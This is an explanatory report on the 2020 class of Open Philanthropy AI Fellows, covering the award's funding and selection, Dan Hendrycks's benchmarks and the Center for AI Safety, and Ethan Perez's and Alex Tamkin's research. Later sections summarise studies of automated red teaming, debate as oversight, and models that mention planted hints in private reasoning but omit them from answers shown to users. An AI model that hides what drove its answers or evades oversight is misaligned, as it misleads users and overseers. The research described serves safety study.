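# The 2020 class of Open Philanthropy AI Fellows

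## The award, the selection and the ten fellows

The Open Phil AI Fellowship was a scholarship programme for doctoral students in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, ran it and chose five classes of fellows between 2018 and 2022. The third class, of May 2020, had ten members: Alex Tamkin, Clare Lyle, Cody Coleman, Dami Choi, Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Frances Ding, Leqi Liu, Peter Henderson and Stanislav Fort. Open Philanthropy estimated that supporting them would cost about $2.3 million over five years.

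Hendrycks now directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and Perez leads a team at the AI company Anthropic. The fellowship's counterfactual effect on careers like these is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the award. Any estimate of that effect has to start with what the money paid for and whom the funder was trying to pick.

### The funder and its reasons

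Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), but Good Ventures remained its main source of money. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) gives the same figures for the 2020 class's grant as Open Philanthropy's own page. The grant was about one per cent of what the organisation recommended in 2019, which Holden Karnofsky put at more than $200 million in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving, citing its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

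The fellowship was part of a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy believed that progress in AI might eventually change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had. It thought the most likely result was a large gain in human well-being, but it also saw significant risks. It gave the fellows a "broad mandate" rather than commissioning research on particular dangers. They were to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable, discuss it with like-minded students and professors, and then do whatever they thought most likely to make AI turn out well.

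The funder also hoped to build a community with "a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to learn about each other's work and meet other researchers.

### What the award paid

Applications for this class closed on 25 October 2019. GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a listing by the Rutgers University office that helps graduate students find grants, describes an award of a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees, each year through the fifth year of the PhD. The following year's call offered the same sums and gave more detail. According to UCSB GradPost's report of that call, payment started in the year of selection, and full-time PhD students in any country could apply with any research topic within AI.

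Fellows received $50,000 a year in stipend and research money, so the total depended on how far into the PhD they were when the award began. Hendrycks was a second-year student in May 2020. A student entering the third year had three funded years left, worth $150,000 plus tuition and fees. A student just starting the PhD would have received $250,000 over five years, plus any tuition.

The $2.3 million total averages $230,000 per fellow, which is less than five full years of stipend and research money alone, so many of the ten must have been some way into their degrees. If the average fellow had three years left, about $80,000 would remain for tuition and fees, or about $26,700 a year. With four years left, only $30,000 would remain, or $7,500 a year. The three-year figure seems more likely because six of the ten attended private American universities, but Open Philanthropy gave no breakdown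 and described the total as an estimate that would change with tuition costs and exchange rates.

All ten had already started their doctorates when the funder chose them, and Lyle was at Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship. The award therefore did not decide whether they would begin research careers, but it may have changed who funded them. A student whose stipend does not come from an adviser's grant can have more say over what to work on. The funder seems to have been willing to replace other funding. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a notice for the 2022 class, invited applications from students who already had funding but liked the programme's mission and community. The notice also mentioned possible renewal after five years, which the listing for the 2020 class did not.

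### How the funder chose

More than 380 people applied and Open Philanthropy chose ten, about 2.6 per cent. It said it selected them for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in putting the large and lasting effects of AI at the centre of their research. Most selective science scholarships would look for the first three. Only the last relates to the funder's particular purpose, and an applicant could have that interest without having worked on the subject.

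Catherine Olsson and Daniel Dewey were the grant investigators, the staff members who examine a grant before the organisation recommends it. Collins (2020), in *Catherine Olsson '08*, describes Olsson as a senior program associate who had earlier worked at two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how Olsson and Dewey weighed the criteria against each other.

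The fellowship took one applicant in 38, largely for academic excellence, so it probably chose people who would have done well anyway. A fellow's later success is therefore weak evidence that the money mattered. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be far more informative, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### The five classes

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) reports more than 180 applicants for the first class, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) reports more than 175 for the second. The number of applicants more than doubled for the third class, in 2020, and then held steady.

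The published figures for 2021 conflict. The text of Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives four fellows and $1,000,000, but the same page profiles five people. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives five fellows and $1,300,000. Five is probably right, since the $300,000 difference is roughly the amount of one more award.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total | Average per fellow |
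|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | about $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | about $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 5 (or 4) | 397 | $1,300,000 (or $1,000,000) | $260,000 (or $250,000) |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | $1,840,000 | about $167,000 |

The low average for 2022 has at least two likely causes. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that makes grants on AI risk, paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows. Another fellow was already in the fifth year of a PhD.

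No class followed the one in 2022, the last year in the list of fellowship grants that Open Philanthropy still displayed in November 2025. The organisation does not seem to have announced the programme's end or given a reason for it.

### A bet on people

Around the time of the third class, outsiders who cared about AI risk were asking what the fellowship was for. An anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in using evidence and careful reasoning to do good, had counted the fellows among the "early-career AI safety researchers" whom funders already supported. Catherine Olsson corrected this, writing that the fellows were "mostly not" such researchers.

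Olsson's comment is undated. It is below a reply she wrote on 14 May 2020 on *All of catherio's Comments + Replies*, the forum's page for her username, which appears to list posts from newest to oldest. The comment is therefore probably older than the reply, and she most likely meant the classes of 2018 and 2019.

The description also fits the third class. Of the ten profiles that Open Philanthropy published in May 2020, only Hendrycks's uses the word "safe" or "alignment", the usual term for research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Several others mention related aims, such as reliability or inferring what people prefer. But the class also included a student working on cheaper training and another applying machine learning to X-ray astrophysics. By 2022, the profiles of six of the eleven fellows mentioned aligning AI with what people value or want.

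Olsson's comment implies a bet on people more than on projects. The funder would pay for able researchers who took the long-run effects of AI seriously, put them in touch with one another, and hope that some would turn to work that reduced the risks or carry the concern into the universities and companies they later joined. Such a bet can succeed even if the typical fellow writes a thesis with no bearing on safety, and it takes years to judge. The anonymous writer saw at once that the case for funding must then be "quite different", and dropped the fellows from the argument.

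Ryan Carey, who worked on AI risk, made the most detailed criticism on 12 May 2020. Carey was commenting on a copy of the funder's annual review that Gertler (2020), in *Open Philanthropy*, had posted to the forum. Carey thought the selection gave substantial weight to an applicant's supervisor, institution and publications, and very little to whether the research was relevant. Carey had come across only a few of the fellows' papers while working on AI risk. Better-informed people had argued that excellent researchers in unrelated areas tend to accept such money without changing direction much, and Carey wrote that this "sounds about right to me".

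Olsson replied two days later. She asked Carey to see the fellowship as a community as well as a set of individual scholarships, and as a project that would take several years to build. Carey answered that a community's effects might also depend on how relevant its members' research was, but expressed uncertainty about this and interest in seeing the results. Olsson had offered to explain her thinking in a call, which had not taken place as of September 2020.

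Her reply gives a reason to be patient but no evidence that fellows do change direction, and with the first class only two years old, there could hardly have been much. Carey's evidence was also weak, because one reader's impression of which papers turn up is a rough measure, and students chosen in 2019 or 2020 had had little time to publish anything new. Settling the question would require knowing whether fellows who were not working on safety when they won the award moved towards it afterwards, and whether they did so more than similar students who did not receive the award.

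Open Philanthropy was trying to develop a way to measure its own impact at the time. In the annual review that Gertler copied, it mentioned one completed case study and several shorter write-ups, all kept internal partly because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. It reported growing clarity about criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, where its giving was older and aimed at nearer-term results, but made no such claim for AI. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of the fellowship since.

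### The ten in 2020

Four of the fellows were at Stanford and two at the University of California, Berkeley. The others were at Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Oxford and Toronto. Four of the ten had already spent time at Google.

Six of the ten fellows had an adviser who also supervised a fellow in another year, and one of Choi's supervisors, Chris Maddison, had been a fellow himself in 2018. This overlap fits Carey's remark about the weight given to supervision, although a few well-known research groups may simply attract many of the strongest applicants. It also means that some of the community the funder wanted to foster existed before the funder got involved.

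Two terms come up repeatedly in the fellows' research. Robustness is how well a model (the program that training produces) keeps working on inputs unlike those in its training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The table is based on the funder's descriptions from May 2020.

| Fellow | University | Advisers | Research as described in 2020 |
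|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Tamkin | Stanford | Noah Goodman | Unsupervised learning (learning without human-provided labels): how to understand and guide systems that form general-purpose representations of the world |
| Clare Lyle | Oxford | Yarin Gal, Marta Kwiatkowska | Theory of generalisation (why models work on data they have not seen), and algorithms based on it |
| Cody Coleman | Stanford | Matei Zaharia, Peter Bailis | Cheaper and simpler machine learning: benchmarks for hardware and software, and methods for picking the most useful training data |
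| Dami Choi | Toronto | David Duvenaud, Chris Maddison | Faster, more reliable and more interpretable training of neural networks, through assumptions built into the learning method |
| Dan Hendrycks | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Dawn Song | The components of safe AI: robustness in unforeseen situations, and tasks that measure a model's alignment with human values |
| Ethan Perez | New York University | Kyunghyun Cho, Douwe Kiela | Learning methods that could in the long run answer questions people cannot, where human-labelled examples run out |
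| Frances Ding | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt, Moritz Hardt | Reliable systems with positive and equitable social effects; algorithms that cope with changing environments and with people who adapt to them |
| Leqi Liu | Carnegie Mellon | Zachary Lipton | Systems that infer people's preferences from their behaviour and help them reach their goals, drawing on social science |
| Peter Henderson | Stanford | Dan Jurafsky | Robust decision-making based on cause and effect, especially in language; reproducible evaluation; machine learning in law and government |
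| Stanislav Fort | Stanford | Surya Ganguli | A scientific understanding of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks); applications in physics, from X-ray astrophysics to quantum computing |

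## Dan Hendrycks: robustness, benchmarks and the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks was already working on AI safety when he won the fellowship, and other researchers relied on his work. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel introduced the GELU, a mathematical function that many later language models use. In 2019 he and Thomas Dietterich published a benchmark for how well image classifiers cope with noise, blur and bad weather. The award is therefore unlikely to have changed his direction. It could still have given him more time or freedom, and three of his best-known papers came out in the four months after Open Philanthropy announced it.

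### Three papers of 2020

Image classifiers often fail on pictures that differ from their training photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) measured this for several kinds of difference. For one test, ImageNet-R, they collected 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, tattoos, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then asked classifiers trained only on ordinary photographs to name the objects. ResNet-50, a widely used model, misclassified 7.9 per cent of ordinary photographs in those categories and 63.9 per cent of the renditions.

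Other tests changed the setting instead of the style. In one, the researchers trained a model to sort street-level pictures of shopfronts by type of business, then tested it on pictures from another country, an earlier year or an older camera. They also tried remedies, including a new one called DeepAugment, which passed each training image through a second neural network whose internal workings they had altered. This produced distorted but recognisable copies to train on. Together with an earlier technique, DeepAugment cut ResNet-50's error on the renditions to 53.2 per cent, but such methods helped little with shopfronts in a new country. No method helped with every kind of change, so a gain on one robustness test is weak evidence of robustness in general.

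In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. To make a short commonsense item, a paid worker wrote two similar first-person scenarios, only one of which described a clear wrong. In an invented example, a babysitter settles a child with a story in one scenario and with a sleeping pill in the other. Other workers labelled the scenarios, and the researchers dropped those on which the workers disagreed. A model reads a scenario and must decide whether the narrator did wrong.

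Longer items came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The team kept only posts on which at least 95 per cent of voters agreed. For well-being, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, and the model had to rank each pair the same way. The best model averaged about 71 per cent on the ordinary test and about 48 per cent on a harder set that earlier models had got wrong.

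Removing disputed cases gives each item a defensible answer, but it also removes most of what makes ethics difficult. The workers came from the United States, Canada and Britain, so calling their judgements "shared" overstates how widely they are held. A model can also correctly label an act as wrong and still do it. Hendrycks and others later addressed this with tests of conduct such as MACHIAVELLI (2023), which scores AI agents' behaviour in text-based games.

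The most influential of the three was *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), usually shortened to MMLU. Students collected 15,908 four-option questions from free online sources, including practice papers for professional exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, averaged 43.9 per cent after seeing a few worked examples, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It scored 69 per cent on US foreign policy and 26 per cent on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, had the best average in the paper's final version, at 48.9 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90 per cent.

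### What the fellowship paid for

In both the ethics paper and the MMLU paper, Hendrycks acknowledges the Open Philanthropy fellowship and a Graduate Research Fellowship from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American government's main funder of basic science. A separate NSF award supported the research in both papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on long-run risks, paid for the ethics dataset.

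The NSF fellowship pays a stipend for three years, so Hendrycks would probably have had an income for much of his remaining doctorate without Open Philanthropy, though perhaps with less research money. The award also had little time to affect the three papers. The robustness paper came out in June 2020, about a month after the announcement, and the other two followed in August and September. At least the first must have been nearly finished when he won.

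Hendrycks completed his doctorate in 2022, so he probably drew on the award for about two years, worth $100,000 in stipend and research money. He and his colleagues thank Alex Tamkin, another of the ten fellows, for comments on the MMLU paper. This is one small sign of the community that the funder hoped for, though researchers often read each other's drafts without sharing a funder.

### Humanity's Last Exam

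MMLU remained a hard test for about three years. OpenAI reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90 per cent for Gemini Ultra that December. Scores near the top also became harder to interpret, because some of the questions contained errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated the share at about 6.5 per cent.

Hendrycks has credited the idea for a successor to a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing tests were too easy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions at the edge of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports that contributors first put each question to several leading models, and the system rejected those the models could answer. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that the models could not answer.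 Specialists with graduate training reviewed these and suggested revisions, and then organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set of 2,500.

The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8 per cent, partly because the filter had selected questions that models of the time got wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Claude had tools and the early models did not, but the improvement in under two years was still large.

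Its answer key has also drawn criticism. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions. The filter may have contributed to this, because a good model will "fail" a question if the answer in the key is wrong.

A more basic objection is that a test of general ability helps the people who are trying to increase that ability. Developers can use it to see which changes improve a model, and a respected score gives them something to compete over. MMLU scores featured prominently in the launches of GPT-4 and Gemini. Hendrycks himself argued, with Mantas Mazeika in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), that safety researchers should improve safety relative to general capabilities and avoid work that mainly advances capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024), which he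 wrote with Richard Ren and others, showed that scores on many supposed safety benchmarks, including his own ETHICS, rise with general capability.

He and his co-authors justify Humanity's Last Exam by arguing that scientists and policymakers need a common measure of what AI can do before they can discuss its risks or decide how to govern it. This is a reasonable defence of measurement, and companies would have built their own tests anyway. But this defence implies that the exam measures capability, and it does not show that governments gained more from the scores than developers did. By the standard of the 2022 paper, MMLU and its successor are hard to count as safety research, although they may still have been worth making.

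### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022, as Hendrycks was finishing at Berkeley. Its technical researchers have worked on reading and steering the internal states of language models, testing whether safeguards withstand attack, and removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. To support the work on removing knowledge, CAIS and its partners published the WMDP benchmark in 2024. Its multiple-choice questions are a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

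CAIS also runs a computing cluster that outside safety researchers can use for free. University groups often cannot afford to train or test large models, so other funders might have been slower to replace the cluster than any other part of CAIS's work. CAIS has also offered training through an online course, a textbook and a fellowship for philosophers. In 2026 it advertised a paid three-month fellowship for scholars in economics, law and international relations, according to the newsletter issue *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*.

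The centre became widely known on 30 May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named no policy, which made it easy to sign, but it showed that the people building the most advanced systems would publicly call them a possible threat to human survival. Critics such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that it distracted from harms AI was already causing.

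### Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS

Open Philanthropy gave far more money to Hendrycks's organisation than to his doctorate. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists four grants. *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, both from Open Philanthropy's main donor, Good Ventures, give dates for the second and third.

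| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a robustness workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |

The grants total $12,485,288, more than five times the estimated cost of the whole 2020 class. Open Philanthropy calls the last one an "exit grant" that would cover about one year of operations. Such grants give an organisation time to find other funding. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support, which had begun less than a year before it recommended the exit grant.

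The fellowship may have made a large first grant easier to approve, because Open Philanthropy had known Hendrycks for more than two years by November 2022. But MMLU had made him prominent by then, and CAIS had another large backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange said in a 2023 court filing that it had paid the centre $6.5 million between May and September 2022. CAIS could evidently raise money without Open Philanthropy, both before and after these grants.

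### From deterrence to the MisAnthropic Statement

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building AI far beyond human ability, since the winner might dominate everyone else. A state that feared this could sabotage the rival's project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They also recommended keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building up domestic chip manufacturing.

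The analogy has weak points. Governments can see a missile launch, but they may not be able to tell how close a secret AI project is to success, or whether an attack has set it back for long. A state that overestimates its rival's progress might attack unnecessarily. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the danger would be greatest once AI systems could do AI research by themselves and each generation could quickly build the next. This process, known as recursive self-improvement, was also central to his dispute with Anthropic the following year.

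Hendrycks became an adviser to Musk's company xAI in 2023, for a token salary and no shares, and later advised Scale AI. He has since stopped advising AI companies, which removed an obvious conflict of interest. His past work for xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, may still be relevant to anyone assessing his criticism of Anthropic.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised it. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the centre as merely joining the coalition. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS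 led the effort, and the statement's contact addresses belong to CAIS.

The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Dietterich, Hendrycks's co-author from 2019, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and campaigners who want to pause its development. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the next evening, and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The protest did not stop the share sale, which raised over $81 billion. The breadth of the list is weak evidence for the charges, since people with opposite views of AI can dislike the same company for different reasons.

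CAIS made three main charges, as Constantin reported them:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company and, in their view, uses that reputation for commercial and political gain.

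Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Earlier in the autumn, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety, the company had claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

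Anthropic does not dispute the danger. It warned investors in its prospectus of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also gave a public reason for changing the scaling policy, which makes the signatories' word "quietly" questionable. As Futurism reported, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The centre had answered this reasoning in its newsletter months before the statement, arguing that looser commitments speed up development, which then gives every company a reason to loosen further. Each side is predicting how competitors would react to a pause, and the statement offers no evidence about that.

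Anthropic's record on lobbying is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, a safety bill co-sponsored by CAIS's sister organisation, and then judged that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) examined the company's leaked draft of a federal bill and found it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He thought Anthropic's safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate, and that even the best available company could fall short of what the situation requires.

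## Ethan Perez, Alex Tamkin and Stanislav Fort: Anthropic and after

Three of the ten fellows went to work at Anthropic, which Hendrycks's centre campaigned against in 2026. Ethan Perez leads a research team there. Alex Tamkin has studied how people use the company's AI, Claude. Stanislav Fort left and later co-founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find security flaws in software.

### Questions people cannot answer

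Developers often train question-answering systems on human-written answers. If people are wrong, the system learns their mistakes, and if nobody knows the answer, it has nothing to learn from. In his doctoral thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Perez described this as a mismatch between the training goal (answering as people do) and the real one (answering correctly).

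Perez cared about AI safety before he won the fellowship. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says in its profile *Ethan Perez* that its website and a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew him to the subject as an undergraduate. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of 80,000 Hours, so its money may have influenced Perez indirectly before it funded him directly.

One of Perez's early ideas was to break a hard question into easier ones. Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, worked with questions that require facts from two texts, such as what profession H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus had in common. They gathered about 10 million simple questions, mostly from the web, and for each hard question picked two that resembled it but differed from each other. A model trained on these rough matches learned to write its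 own sub-questions, without human examples of how to split a question. A second model answered the sub-questions, and a third used the results to answer the original question.

On HotpotQA, a standard benchmark for such questions, the average overlap with the correct answer rose from 77.0 to 80.1 out of 100, and on a version with deliberately misleading passages it rose from 65.2 to 76.2. The gain came from finding the right sentences in the source texts, because the last model did just as well when it received those sentences without the sub-questions.

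An error in an early step could also make the final answer wrong. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older, the system looked up a footballer called Terry Richardson, born in 1999, and chose Morton. The question was probably about the photographer of the same name, who is older than Morton. People could already answer all the questions in this benchmark, and the last model still learned from human answers, so the experiment was only a small step towards Perez's larger aim.

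The paper acknowledges the Open Philanthropy fellowship and an NSF fellowship, the same two awards that Hendrycks held. But its first version came out in February 2020, three months before the funder announced the class. Perez also worked on retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. He writes in his thesis that he and Douwe Kiela had the initial idea and that he built the first version. Companies now use the technique widely, but the paper introducing it appeared in May 2020, so the award could have contributed little to the work.

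### One model tests another

Perez did his best-known doctoral work during an internship at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its faults before other people do. Companies had relied on people to write the attacks, which is slow and expensive. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated it in three steps:

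1. A language model writes test questions. The researchers gave it the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and let it continue until they had half a million different questions.
2. A chatbot answers each question. Theirs used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. A classifier, a smaller model trained on conversations that people had labelled, flags the replies it considers offensive.

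The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7 per cent. Most of the questions were harmless, so ordinary users could have run into the same problems. The chatbot kept repeating a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training text, which suggested that removing such material might help. Another 1,709 replies copied at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. In a test about phone numbers, the chatbot sometimes gave out real ones in the wrong context, including a suicide helpline.

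When the researchers trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time. But 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had led it to repeat one successful topic. A high success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has tried a wide range of questions.

The method also depends on the classifier, which can be biased and can only find the kind of harm it was built to recognise. Perez and his colleagues recommended combining the method with human testing. Thirty-seven of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies did not appear in a dataset that human testers had produced.

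This paper also acknowledges both fellowships, and it came out nearly two years into the award, so the money had time to affect the work. But DeepMind supplied the model and employed all the other authors. Open Philanthropy also gave Perez a separate grant to hire collaborators in the last year of his PhD. That grant may have made more difference than the stipend, since the NSF was also supporting him and few PhD students can hire anyone.

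### Debate

Unlike insults, which a classifier can recognise, wrong answers may go unnoticed by a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth against an opponent looking for weaknesses. Perez credits their paper with inspiring his thesis.

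*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), on which Perez was senior author, tested the idea on questions about science-fiction stories. Two language models read the story, and each argued for one of two possible answers. The judge, a person or another model, could not read the story. The debaters had three rounds and a total of 900 words. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the text, so the judge knew which ones were real.

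The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the other, the judge could question a single adviser who had read the story and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Judge | Correct with no help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

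Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the unaided model did no better than chance. With debate, people came close to the 89 per cent that readers of the stories had achieved in earlier research on similar questions. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This matters for oversight because AI systems are likely to become more persuasive whether or not anyone wants them to. Human judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters.

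Two studies from 2022, one co-authored by Perez, had found that one or two turns of debate did not help people with hard reading questions. The positive result may therefore depend on the set-up. Khan and colleagues doubted that debate would work as well without verified quotations, since a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Their judges also differed from the debaters mainly in what they had read. A future system might reason in ways that the judge cannot follow, and a quotation tool would then be of little use.

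The paper does not list the fellowship among its sources of support. Perez had finished his doctorate in 2022 and was by then working at Anthropic.

### Perez's team at Anthropic

According to his page at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, Perez is still at Anthropic and heads a safety team whose subjects include adversarial robustness and AI control. Some of his research examines how models might get past safeguards or human oversight, and how to prevent it.

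Perez's profile on the forum LessWrong lists *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a project that returns to the question of his thesis. It describes a way to train a model without human labels. The model first labels a set of examples itself, and a program removes logical contradictions. The researchers then divide the examples into groups, train the model on all but one group, and have it relabel the group it has not seen. Repeating this produces labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and debate have both matched training on correct labels. But consistent labels can still share a mistake, which would be hard to notice without an answer key.

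He has also studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer, including in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A separate study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), planted misleading hints in questions for 12 models with downloadable weights and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8 per cent, it mentioned the hint in neither place. Someone who checks only the answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

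In January 2026 Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Perez among the authors, asked what kind of mistakes capable models make. A model might pursue the wrong goal consistently, or it might behave erratically. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from inconsistency.

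Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. Incoherence is a share of total error and doesn't measure how serious the errors are, so one rare but consistent failure could do more damage than many scattered ones. The commercial models in the study, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer systems handle much longer tasks.

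### Alex Tamkin: from unlabelled data to Claude's users

At Stanford, Tamkin worked on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. One common method trains the model to recognise that two distorted copies come from the same picture. Researchers have to choose distortions that leave the important content intact. They had good ones for photographs, such as cropping and changing the colours, but not for many other kinds of data.

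In *Viewmaker Networks* (2020), Tamkin, Mike Wu and Noah Goodman trained a second network to create the distortions. This network learns to make the matching task difficult, but a limit on how much it can change each input stops it from destroying the content. On a standard set of small photographs, the method worked about as well as the hand-made recipe. On speech recordings and data from wearable sensors, where researchers had less experience designing distortions, it beat the existing ones by an average of 9 and 17 percentage points respectively.

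Tamkin's work at Anthropic concerns people more than training methods. An AI company needs to know how people use its products, but reading their conversations would invade their privacy. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues, describes a system in which Claude reads the conversations and summarises each one, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups that are too small, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

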